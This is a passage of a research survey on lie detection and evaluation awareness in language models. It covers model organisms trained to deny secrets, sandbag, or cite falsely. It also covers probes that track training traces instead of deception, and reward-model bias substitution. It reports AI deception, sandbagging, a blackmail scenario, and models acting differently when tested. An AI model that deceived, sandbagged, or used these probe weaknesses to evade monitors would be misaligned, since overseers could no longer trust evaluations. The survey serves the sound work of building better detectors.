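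In real use, an agent that runs code or sends messages can act against its own statements, which is better evidence of deception than two conflicting sentences in a chat. But real cases also have more possible explanations, and in 2025 Smith and colleagues thought models might not yet deceive strategically in natural settings at all. They still recommend studying real use, because a detector for a specified kind of real misbehaviour would be useful even if the behaviour were a reflex.

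Censorship offers a partly natural example. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. They labelled the answers by comparing them with facts that GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, had supplied and another model had checked. The Qwen models' answers were often false but sometimes true, which suggests that the models had learned the facts. Better evidence came from training one of them on honesty data about unrelated subjects. Over ten attempts at each question, the share of the facts included in its answers rose from 26% to 73%, although the new data contained none of them.

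The censored models could also classify their own answers as true or false nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini could. So the models have the relevant knowledge, and nobody had to build a model organism to get the falsehoods. But a censored answer may be a trained response to a sensitive topic, like the opossum's, and a model that can state a fact in one conversation may not use it in another.

The last workaround is to train the detector on simple cases and hope it generalises. Smith and colleagues object that nobody could tell whether it had, and a developer would want evidence that it had before halting a deployment because the detector fired. They don't claim that the workaround will fail.

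They also propose a test that needs no labels for individual lies. Two equally skilled players play a game in which lying helps a player win, and one of them gets the lie detector. If that player wins well over half the games, the detector is useful. An artifact could still affect the result. In the party game Werewolf, the players with the secret werewolf role have the most reason to lie, so a detector might succeed by recognising the role rather than the lies.

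### Checking the belief before calling it a lie

Cooney and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to put some of this into practice in June 2026. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes is false when it makes it, whether or not it intends to deceive. This makes the task circular, because they need a way to detect a lie before they can show that the model is lying. They can therefore use only lies that at least one method can detect.

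They first looked at seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. In many cases the makers had checked only that the behaviour appeared. The makers of one set of sandbagging models wrote that these "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Many of the organisms were built on Llama-3.3-70B, whose reports about itself are also unreliable. Before it was trained to be a model organism, it confessed to hidden behaviours it didn't have on 31 of 160 questions, while two newer Qwen models did so on 1 and 4.

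The team then built 13 model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some secretly believe that the user is a woman, and some that the user is a man. Others deliberately do badly at maths questions in English, invent citations about AI safety, or steer users away from harming animals. To make each one, the team wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and had the original model answer about 2,000 questions with that prompt. Another model tidied up the answers, and the team trained the Qwen model to reproduce them without the prompt. The finished organism mentions its secret in its reasoning but denies it in its answer.

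The researchers kept a lie for testing only if the reasoning just before it clearly showed that the model believed otherwise. That reasoning alone is weak evidence, because the system prompt had told the model to reason this way and the training copied the reasoning along with the answers. The researchers therefore gave some of the organisms new tasks where the belief would matter without anyone asking about it. One was to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the past participle depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models acted on their belief in 60% of such tasks when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. A model could hold the belief and still score below 100%, since a good answer often doesn't require it. An earlier model organism trained to believe that the user was female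 assumed a male user 23% of the time.

For comparison, the team built a set of prompted lies called Varied Deception. It uses trivia questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, with 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. The team tested four detectors on both kinds of lie:

- Apollo's instruction-trained probe.
- A new "Did you lie?" probe, which asks the model that question and reads the activations at its yes-or-no answer.
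- A classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspected lie and uses the probabilities of the answers.
- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the reasoning and the answer but not the system prompt.

On prompted lies, detectors tended to be more accurate on more capable models, with rank correlations between accuracy and the model's score on a general capability index ranging from 0.41 to 0.71 across detectors. Part of the judge's trend probably reflects whether there was any reasoning to read. Its four lowest scores, between 0.52 and 0.60, were on Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 models, which aren't trained to reason before answering. For the other detectors, the trend may arise simply because stronger models carry a clearer trace of the instruction to lie, since the system prompt matches the label throughout Varied Deception.

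The three detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse on trained lies. Balanced accuracy in this table averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.50. All figures are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
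| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe looks useless by balanced accuracy and mediocre by AUROC. Its AUROC of 0.75 is well above chance. Much of the fall in balanced accuracy therefore came from a badly placed threshold, which the team had set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests. Apollo's own study also had a threshold problem, because the released code set one from individual tokens instead of whole responses. When Cooney corrected this, the share of deceptive role-play responses caught fell from 96% to 73.2%.

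Was it the training that defeated the detectors, or the kind of lie? To find out, the team gave the gender secret to an untrained Qwen 3.5 27B as a system prompt. Apollo's probe and the unrelated questions still did no better than chance, so training can't be the main reason they failed on this secret. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training the model did cause its decline. (Later stress tests exposed other weaknesses in this probe.)

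The judge scored 0.82 on trained lies, but this score reflects the artifact Smith and colleagues had warned about. The team had kept only lies in which the model wrote the contrary belief in its reasoning, which the judge reads. The same selection could have helped the probes, since activations on an answer can reflect the reasoning before it, but the probes still did badly.

Of the three labelling problems, this design deals best with prompts that change beliefs. The evidence of the belief comes just before the lie in the same conversation, so nobody has to assume that the belief survived a change of context. The design only partly addresses the worry about reflexes. A model that picks the feminine form in a new French sentence has probably learned more than a fixed reply to questions about gender, but its denial could still be automatic.

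The role-play problem mostly remains. The team's definition of a lie does not address intent, and most of the organisms reason that denying the secret is their policy, which is not obviously different from an actor following a script. The animal-welfare model comes closest to the poker player. The researchers instructed it to reason that if it admitted what it was doing, users would stop using it and it could no longer protect animals. That is a reason to make users believe something false, though the researchers wrote it.

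## Detectors trained on models made to misbehave (2025–2026)

Researchers build model organisms because ordinary models rarely misbehave on demand. They usually do this by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Even if the resulting model is truly deceptive, fine-tuning also changes much else about it. If every bad example comes from the fine-tuned model and every harmless one from the original, a detector can get a perfect score by recognising the extra training rather than deception.

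### Reading the training off unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how strong the trace of such training can be. They ran each organism and its original on 10,000 passages of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the organism's behaviour. At the middle layer, for each of the first five tokens, they computed

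δⱼ = average over passages of [h_tuned(j) − h_original(j)]

where h(j) is the list of activations at token j. If fine-tuning had changed the model only where its new behaviour was relevant, these differences should contain little of interest.

The team read them in two ways. First, they inserted δ into a prompt that normally makes the model repeat a word, and checked which words it predicted instead. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, these included "culinary" and "masterful". Second, they added a multiple of δ to the model's activations while it answered everyday requests. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, one model organism produced the phrase "a cozy cat coffee". Its makers had given it a preference for cats by training it only on sequences of numbers.

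The study covered 33 organisms built on seven models. Twenty were trained to treat false facts as true, six to give bad advice, six to conceal a word in a guessing game, and one to express a love of cats. An agent running on GPT-5 had to identify the purpose of each organism's training. With the two readings and up to five questions to the models, it identified at least the broad objective for 91% of the organisms. With 50 questions but no readings, it did so for 39%.

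Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every training example is about the same subject, so a model can lower its loss by always being ready for that subject. To check, they replaced the part of the tuned model's activations that lies along δ with the original model's:

h_new = P·h_original + (I − P)·h_tuned

Here P keeps only the component along δ and I − P keeps everything else. All three models then predicted the fine-tuning data less well. Two of them predicted ordinary text better, as we would expect if the trace was overfitting. The third did slightly worse on ordinary text, but no more than when the team replaced unrelated directions.

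### Does ordinary training leave such a trace?

Minder and colleagues warn that these organisms may be poor stand-ins for models that picked up a behaviour in ordinary post-training, the broad training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. They applied the same method to three chatbots and found no clear trace of their chat training. But chat training has no single subject, so a measure that counts on-topic words would come out low even if the training had left a strong trace. Their test on models adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images is more informative, since each of these has a subject. The trace almost disappeared there too, although the agent could still sometimes name the objective from it.

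Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the inference more directly by giving small models the same quirk, such as a preference for Italian food, in seven ways. In the most realistic version, they built the quirk into the preference data from the real post-training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model. They adjusted the training so that all versions of a quirk showed it about equally often, because a stronger quirk might be easier to find.

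They then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average across the trained organisms, but only 10.8% for those with the quirk built into post-training. With the oracle, these organisms were the hardest or second-hardest to read in every family, though there was an exception with another tool. At least for harmless quirks in models of about a billion parameters, the results support the warning that success on a narrowly trained organism overstates how well a tool would do on a more realistic one.

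The easy cases are still relevant. Cloud and Slocum (2025) point out in *Narrow Finetuning Is Different* that OpenAI's customers can fine-tune models narrowly and deploy them, and that the post-training of leading models is probably much narrower than their initial training.

### Mixing in other data

Minder and colleagues advise anyone building a model organism to mix in as much unrelated training data as possible, provided the model still learns the behaviour. In their experiments, adding 4,000 unrelated texts to 40,000 texts about the false facts weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5. Llama 3.2 1B lost the trace with the first 4,000 unrelated texts, but it also learned the false facts less well.

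Later results make this repair look less dependable. Szablewski and colleagues also mixed unrelated data and fine-tuning data in equal amounts, and used the activation oracle to compare eight pairs of organisms. Mixing made the quirk harder to find in two pairs, easier in two, and about as easy in the other four. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares the two models' scores for possible next words, found more on-topic words than the 2025 method at every ratio up to two parts unrelated data to one part fine-tuning data. At least some of what mixing hides from one tool can therefore still be found with another.

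Mixing can also add an artifact. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, gave organisms and their originals the same school maths problems, kept the ones both had solved, and asked a language model to tell whose reasoning it was reading. Some organisms trained on a mixture of quirk demonstrations and chat data had become worse at conversation and easier to recognise by their reasoning. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against adding chat data arbitrarily. They suggest averaging the organism's weights with the original's:

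W = (1 − q)·W_original + q·W_organism

A smaller q brings the model closer to the original but weakens the behaviour.

They also found that, across 19 of the organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*, one simple tool for reading activations worked better on those that had kept more of the original model's knowledge and fluency. An organism can be hard to read because its training damaged it, which is a reason not to treat difficulty as a sign of realism.

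### Recognising the model instead of the lie

Traces of this kind matter most when a detector's honest and deceptive examples come from different models. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested this with sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*. Their detectors were probes on text embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a piece of text), so the probes did not need the activations of the model being tested.

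The probes detected 89% of the deceptive answers when the test mixed answers from different models, but 2% (95% interval 0 to 8%) when the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model.

The probes might have done worse on the second test simply because it was harder, so the researchers also compared honest answers from one model with honest answers from another. The probes separated the two groups with high accuracy, although neither group contained deception and a lie detector should have done no better than chance. Together with the collapse in accuracy on same-model answers, this is strong evidence that the probes had learned to recognise the models.

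Lin and colleagues found a different confound in trusted monitoring, in which a model that developers trust rates how suspicious another model's output looks. Suspicion ratings had a correlation of −0.66 with correctness, so wrong answers tended to look more suspicious. Wrong answers are a real correlate of sandbagging, but a model that doesn't know the right answers also gives them.

*Same Question, Different Lies* proposes an alternative that checks for consistency by asking the same question in several wordings. A model that lacks an ability should be confused in much the same way each time, while one that is feigning has to choose how to appear weak, and its choices may be inconsistent. The method caught 67% of sandbagging at a false-positive rate of 5%. If one case in a hundred were sandbagging, only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

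The method doesn't train on labelled lies, so it avoids the most direct way of learning an artifact. But it would presumably miss a model that settled on one wrong answer and repeated it. The 67% also doesn't show that the probes missed a signal in the individual answers, because the consistency check compared several answers.

Taking all the examples from one model is necessary here, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Hopkins and colleagues trained classifiers on models' own lies, but the classifiers still transferred poorly to other kinds of lies. Anthropic reports that simply asking a larger model often worked better.

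### Probes that read the situation

A developer would most like to know about a harmful action before the model takes it. In the 2026 workshop paper *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi asked whether three kinds of readings of a model's internal state could give that warning.

The first was a direction in activation space that separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original with an AUROC of 1.000. When used as a monitor, it raised no alarms on 143 audited contexts from just before the model's turn, or on 342 cases where the researchers had started an unsafe response and the model continued it. The 342 cases are more informative because the model's behaviour in them was plainly bad. A direction that distinguishes two models does not necessarily distinguish harmful turns from harmless ones within either model.

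The second test applied probes to Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of an unsafe opening that the researchers had inserted. The probes identified the prompt's subject area with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area and tested on another gave no improvement in five of six combinations.

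For the third, they measured emotion-related directions in Gemma-3-27B during a scenario in which the model could resort to blackmail. Two versions of the scenario began with the same text, and the activations were indistinguishable up to the first difference. This was guaranteed, because a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, but it is a useful check on any claim that a probe predicts an action. They also shifted the model's activations along these directions to change its behaviour. The effects looked less specific to emotion once they compared them with the effects of directions for cats, weather, sports and geography.

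*The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* describes a similar mistake with an agent that operates a computer. A probe scored 0.998 at distinguishing clean screens from screens with a visible overlay containing malicious instructions. But the labels only marked whether the overlay was present, so the score isn't evidence that the agent recognised an attack.

### The missing group of examples

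All these tests needed examples made in the same way as the bad ones, but without the bad behaviour. For a false-fact organism, that could be a model fine-tuned on equally repetitive documents about true facts. For the computer agent, it could be a harmless overlay.

| | Behaves badly | Behaves well |
|---|---|---|
| Had the special training | Model organism | Matched control |
| Had no special training | Natural misbehaviour | Original model |

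The usual comparison uses only the organism and the original, where the training and the behaviour always go together. Write s for a detector's average score on each group. Then

s_organism − s_original = (s_organism − s_control) + (s_control − s_original)

The first term on the right is the part of the gap that remains when both models have had the same kind of training. The second is the part that appears without any bad behaviour. If the second term accounts for nearly the whole gap, the detector is responding to the training. The control can't show whether the detector would work on natural misbehaviour, the remaining group in the table.

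In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. Probes separated the two copies almost perfectly, but they also separated two control copies fine-tuned on random data unrelated to honesty, with AUROCs of about 0.99 to 1.00. A perfect score between one model trained to misbehave and one control is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects misbehavior, because a probe can probably tell any two fine-tuned models apart.

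The control and honesty directions had little overlap, so the honesty probe may have detected more than the effects of the training. But its AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 when Zolfaghari paraphrased the questions. Zolfaghari attributes this drop to a dependence on wording. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the probe's near-perfect scores on a different set of questions for four of the five models.

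A stronger design would use several model organisms and several controls, and test the detector on models that were not used to train it. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) provides a useful baseline by repeating the same training with different random seeds and counting a difference from the original model only if it exceeds the differences between the repeats.

Researchers can also find controls within a single model organism. Wang and colleagues trained models with medical biases, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, and tested them on case descriptions with and without the feature that triggers the bias. Because the same model answers both, a detector can't infer the label from the model's identity, but it could still infer it from the trigger. To separate the trigger from the behaviour, the test set also needs cases where the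 trigger is present but the model answers properly.

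## Probes for whether a model knows it is being tested (2025–2026)

Tests of a model's behaviour rely on the model acting the same way in real use (deployment). The ability to tell a test from deployment is called *evaluation awareness*. A model that recognises a test might hide a dangerous skill or refuse requests it would otherwise accept, making it look safer than it is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

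It is easy to count how often a model says it is being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers can ask the model directly, but the question brings up the subject of testing. A probe avoids raising the subject, but it needs labelled examples of prompts from tests and prompts from real use.

### The evidence from 2025

Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each came from a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report that the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

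Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes for Llama-3.3-70B. Their main training set had about 200 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", each with the choices yes and no. They inserted each answer in turn and recorded the activations at the answer's letter. The probe is the difference between two averages:

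v = average h(answer that implies a test) − average h(answer that implies real use)

A new prompt's score is the average of h·v over its tokens. On 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half from tests and half from real use, the probe's AUROC was 0.816. Prompt length alone gave 0.584, the number of special characters gave 0.598, and a random direction gave 0.517. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features rather than spurious correlations. They picked the best of 80 layers using the same 400 prompts, which inflates the score somewhat.

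They then ran the probe on scenarios that researchers use to study deception. It classified all the insider-trading prompts as tests, along with 94.2% of the sandbagging prompts and 80.6% of the role-play prompts. If the probe is accurate, the model internally represents most of these prompts as tests.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that awareness grows with model size as a power law, so developers could forecast it for future models. They measured awareness by how far the AUROC was from 0.5 at the best layer, so an inverted ranking also counted. They left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, and suggested that these models had seen test data in training.

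### Tests look like benchmarks and real use looks like chat

The 400 SAD prompts are a poor way to check whether a probe detects evaluation. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, points out that the test half consists of synthetic multiple-choice questions and the other half of real users' requests. A classifier that only counts words separates the two halves with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicate a test, and words such as "write" and "me" indicate a user.

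Nguyen and colleagues' controls ruled out length and special characters, but not vocabulary. Noël's result means that any direction related to a prompt's format or source could score well. It doesn't prove that Nguyen and colleagues' probe relied on vocabulary, because the word counter was trained on SAD's labels and the probe wasn't. The probe's mistakes suggest that it responded to format. It flagged some real users' requests as tests when they resembled benchmark problems, such as a request to find the non-repeating elements in a list of numbers.

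Heidari and colleagues built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Format can't predict the label in these pairs. But they tested the probe by comparing real conversations with questions from MASK, the honesty benchmark, and these do differ in format. The probe's AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer in all six models.

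They also checked whether the probe predicted which MASK prompts would lead a model to mention being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models, random directions reached a higher peak correlation than the probe did. This is weak evidence against the probe, because no model showed signs of awareness in more than 6.1% of its responses.

Another artifact in transcripts is the identity of the model that wrote them. Li and colleagues had six models judge real-use transcripts written by each of the six. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in the judges' scores, though it should have made no difference because none of the transcripts came from a test. All the judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as most like real use. Replacing up to nine of the last messages with the judge's own text hardly helped. Li and colleagues recommend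 taking real-use transcripts from the same model family as the model under study, much as researchers studying sandbagging need honest and deceptive answers from one model.

### Does awareness grow with size?

The reported growth with size looks less regular within a single model family. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used the same kind of probe on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the AUROC rose from 0.711 in the smallest model to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and ended at 0.730 at 32 billion. In the Gemma 2 family, it fell steadily from 0.756 to 0.586.

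Noël found that changing the prompts that define the probe can make scores rise or fall with model size. He wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as real use, then combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text, with each pair producing a different probe. Across four sizes of Qwen 2.5, the correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the slopes were similar when Noël recomputed them on separate halves of the test prompts, so they seem to reflect the wording rather than chance.

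The scoring method can also give high scores to meaningless probes. Noël took Manek's question pairs and randomly swapped which answer counted as "test", so the resulting directions contained no information about evaluation. When Noël chose the best layer and counted inverted rankings, these directions averaged between 70% and 116% of Manek's distance from chance. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Manek's AUROC of 0.690 is 0.190 from chance, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.203 or 0.220 from chance, depending on how Noël formatted the prompts.

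The trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported held up better. Subtracting the amount that picking the best layer would produce by chance lowered its correlation only from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël has not run the swapped-answer control on the models Chaudhary and colleagues used.

### Crossing format with context

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's format from its context, meaning whether it comes from a test or from real use. The design has four cells, and the last two columns give the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

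| Context and format | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual format | First turns of dialogues in MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real use, casual format | Users' first messages in ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real use, benchmark format | ShareGPT requests rewritten by the language model DeepSeek-V3 | 94.5% | 7.2% |

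The standard probe was trained only on the first and third rows, which are the usual comparison between benchmark questions and chat. The paired probe was trained on all four rows. Both were logistic regressions on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the results for layer 24, and the results for the four other layers that Devbunova reports were nearly the same.

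Benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ShareGPT messages. To stop the standard probe from using length, Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 groups by length and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages for each group. This left 1,076 prompts of similar length on each side. Devbunova did not match the other two cells this way. The rewritten requests were slightly longer and the MuTual turns shorter.

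DeepSeek-V3 made the fourth cell by sorting the requests according to the kind of reasoning they needed and rewriting the suitable ones as multiple-choice questions or maths problems. Sometimes it also filled in an answer. The standard probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests when these leaked answers were included and 94–95% after Devbunova removed them, so the leaks had been hiding part of the effect.

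Another rewrite made the requests formal and academic but kept them free-form. The probe classified almost none of these as tests, which suggests that it responds to the benchmark template rather than to a formal tone.

The 94.5% result is strong evidence that format can override a prompt's origin. The 0% result on casual test items is weaker evidence, because a MuTual item without the rest of the dialogue, the question and the answer choices is only something one person said to another. Even a perfect judge of context might see no sign of a test in it.

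### What the paired probe may have learned

Devbunova's design doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the paired probe learned the underlying concept of evaluation. The argument below is an inference from how the data were made, not a finding of the paper, although the paper lists its use of stand-in datasets as a limitation.

Crossing the cells broke the link between format and label, but a prompt's source still determined its label. Every prompt from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K or MuTual is labelled "test", and every prompt from ShareGPT, rewritten or not, is labelled "real use". A rule that identifies the sources therefore fits the labels as well as a rule that identifies context. Devbunova trained the paired probe on 80% of the pooled prompts and tested it on the other 20%. Both parts contain the same sources, so by the equal-loss argument the test can't distinguish the two rules.

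The sources are probably easy to recognise. A remark from a conversation between two people reads differently from a request to a chatbot, and DeepSeek-V3 may write multiple-choice questions in a distinctive style. A linear probe can combine such cues, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a flat boundary can split four compact groups into any two pairs, unless their centres happen to lie in one plane.

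Two of Devbunova's results fit this reading. The paired probe classified every MuTual turn as a test, although a single turn gives little sign of one. It also classified none of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests. These are collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test whether models refuse. They were not in the probe's training data, and they are the only new evaluation prompts on which the paired probe was tested. Devbunova takes the result as a warning against using such probes as general safety monitors. However, a harmful request may look the same whether it comes from a researcher or a criminal, so even a good probe might miss many such prompts.

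An easy control would be to train a probe on a meaningless grouping of the same cells, with benchmark tests and casual real requests in one group and the other two cells in the second. If this probe also scored close to 100% on held-out prompts, the paired probe's high score would not be evidence that it detects context.

A better test would fill all four cells from new sources, use a different model for the rewriting, and run the paired probe without retraining it. The probe should still work if it had learned context, but probably not if it had learned the sources. Having one model rewrite both the test questions and the real requests would also help, because its style would then appear under both labels.

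### The prompt's origin and the model's belief

Devbunova labels prompts by where they came from, but a developer mostly wants to know whether the model believes it is being tested, because that belief could change its behaviour. The two can differ, since a model given a real request as a multiple-choice question may reasonably conclude that it is being tested.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 32 open models classify Devbunova's prompts as tests or real requests, which provides a way to check this. Llama-3.1-8B, the model Devbunova had probed, classified most benchmark-format prompts of both kinds as tests, as the standard probe had. It was right about more than 90% of the test questions in that format and almost none of the real requests.

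The standard probe's 94.5% may therefore accurately reflect the model's mistaken belief. If so, the paired training moved the probe's scores away from the model's beliefs, which makes the probe better at detecting where prompts come from but worse at detecting awareness. The agreement between the standard probe and the model's answers doesn't prove that the probe detects beliefs, since each could depend on format separately. Researchers could test this by checking whether the probe's scores follow the model's answers when those answers differ across prompts of the same format.

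### One ability or several?

Nayan and colleagues studied 37 models from seven families. On the chat transcripts collected by Needham and colleagues, 24 did better than chance at recognising tests. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, added 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07.

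On Devbunova's crossed prompts, most of this ability disappeared. Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama-3.1-8B from 0.644 to 0.491. The best score was 0.622, from a model with only 1 billion parameters, and another model scored 0.329. Because the scores vary so widely on both sides of chance, the best of the 32 scores is little evidence that any model recognises context independently of format.

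The researchers then compared six measures across the models, including success on the transcripts, success on the crossed prompts, and the score of a probe like that of Nguyen and colleagues. In the only significant correlation of the 15, models that recognised test transcripts better were less likely to change their response to a harmful request when someone described it as hypothetical, real or graded (ρ = −0.79). Success on the transcripts did not correlate significantly with success on the crossed prompts (−0.18) or with the probe score (−0.11). Nayan and colleagues conclude that evaluation awareness is at least three weakly related things and that no single score can represent it.

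Unreliable measures would produce the same pattern. If two tests measure the same ability with reliabilities r₁ and r₂, their expected correlation is only √(r₁ × r₂). Noël estimated the reliability of a probe score based on one pair of prompts at 0.018 for Qwen 2.5, and from 0.012 to 0.263 across three model families. With reliabilities in that range, the expected correlation would be only about 0.11 to 0.51 even with a perfect measure of the same ability. Reliability may be higher across the more varied models in this study, but the missing correlations with the probe score are weak evidence for separate abilities. The practical advice to say which measure a claim is based on applies either way.

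Nayan and colleagues also argue that models represent the difference between tests and real use independently of format. They trained a probe on Gemma-2-9B's activations for the original SAD prompts and tested it on altered versions. The probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher, while the model's own accuracy at classifying the prompts fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%.

But each version of this experiment added the same text to every prompt. One version ended with a request to answer in a particular data format, and another began by announcing that the assistant was "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation". The original wording stayed in place, so the test half still consisted of multiple-choice questions and the other half of users' requests. A classifier that looked for the word "choice" would also have kept working after these changes. The model's accuracy fell because it followed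 the announcement and classified more of the real requests as tests.

### What developers report

Anthropic included probes for evaluation awareness in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report it published with the model. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, then reran tests of harmful actions by agents, deception, sycophancy and knowledge of biology.

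In automated audits, the suppression led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, according to a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also consider this with real users. Mowshowitz says it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right.

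Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Counts of such remarks can also be misleading. Remarks about testing were about 30% more frequent in Claude Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6, but *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview model card, attributes the rise mainly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model worded them.

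Suppressing a representation tests whether it affects behaviour, which a probe's AUROC does not measure. Suppression doesn't show whether the representation is about being tested or about text that looks like a test. Nayan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, adding a direction for "test" to its activations at three layers. This raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded by 7.5 percentage points, whereas adding a random direction lowered it by 2.5 points.

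The comparison with a random direction shows that not every disturbance has this effect, but it can't rule out format as the cause. A better control would be a direction computed from the difference between real requests and the same requests rewritten as multiple-choice questions. If adding or suppressing that direction changed behaviour just as much, the original effect would not be evidence that the model had acted on a belief about being tested.

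## What happens when a bias is removed from a reward model (2025–2026)

Unlike a faulty probe, which gives wrong results about a model without changing it, a faulty reward model shapes the chatbot that developers train on its scores. If they remove a bonus for length, padding no longer raises the chatbot's score, but anything else that the reward model overrates still can.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues study bias substitution, in which a repair makes a reward model depend less on one feature but the chatbot trained with that model then exploits another.

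### Reliance on a feature

Developers usually check a repair on audit data, a fixed collection of responses such as a benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward model's *linear reliance* by fitting its scores on the audit data with a weighted sum of features. With two features φ₁ and φ₂,

score ≈ g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂

where g₁ and g₂ are the weights that make the average squared error smallest. The weight g₁ is the reliance on the first feature. The standard repair subtracts that feature's term from every score:

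repaired score = score − g₁φ₁

Because of how least squares works, fitting the repaired scores to the same data always gives weights of 0 and g₂. Passing the check is therefore no evidence that the repair will help.

An invented example shows what the check can miss. Let L be +1 for a long response and −1 for a short one, and let C be +1 for a confident response and −1 for a hesitant one. The reward model's score is 2L + C + ½LC. The last term adds half a point to responses that are long and confident or short and hesitant, and subtracts half a point from the others. The audit data are the starting chatbot's own responses. Half are long, and 90% of the long ones are hesitant, while 90% of the short ones are confident. In these data, the score's reliance on length is 2 and its reliance on confidence is 1, so the repair subtracts 2L.

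Reinforcement learning with a penalty on drifting from the starting chatbot has a known optimum:

share of a response after training ∝ share before × exp(score / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the shares are:

| Response | Starting share | Original score | Repaired score | Share after training on original score | Share after training on repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
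| Long, confident | 5% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 66% | 20% |
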